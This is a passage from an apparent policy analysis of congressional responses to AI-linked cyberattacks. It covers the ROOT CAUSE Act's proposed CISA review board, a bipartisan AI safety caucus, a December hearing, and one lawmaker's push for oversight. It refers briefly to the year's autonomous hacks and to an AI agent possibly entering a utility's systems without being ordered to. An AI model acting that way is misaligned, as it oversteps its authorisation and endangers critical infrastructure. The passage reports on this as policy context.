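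Some House Republicans want the government to learn more about incidents too. In November, Morgan Luttrell of Texas introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, co-sponsored by Democrat Ritchie Torres of New York. It would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate or punish. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the bill and three related ones. Such a board could establish that nobody had ordered an AI agent to enter a utility's systems, but its findings would probably come too late to help in the first anxious days after an incident. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess serious incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. Two of its three leaders, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, signed the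 September letter.

Binding rules will meet more resistance. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new regulations after the year's autonomous hacks, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted lawmakers to start by assessing the laws already in place (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

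Oversight needs no Republican votes, so from January a Democratic chairman can call Bessent to testify and ask whether the November exchange took place, who staffs the incident channel and whether anyone has tested it. The public doesn't have those answers yet, and getting them would take almost no effort.

Walkinshaw doesn't appear to have said publicly that he is seeking a particular post in the new Congress. In June, he discussed plans to scrutinise the administration's contracting and push for AI policy, according to *Lawmaker warns of administration’s ‘fetishization’ of Silicon Valley startups* (Kelley, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026). As of 5 December, no other lawmaker appears to have responded publicly to his call, and neither does the White House or the Chinese government. If he keeps his seat on Homeland Security, he can work directly on defending water utilities. But a bill on the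 dialogue would normally go through Foreign Affairs or Armed Services, so he would need Meeks, Smith or one of their colleagues to take it up.
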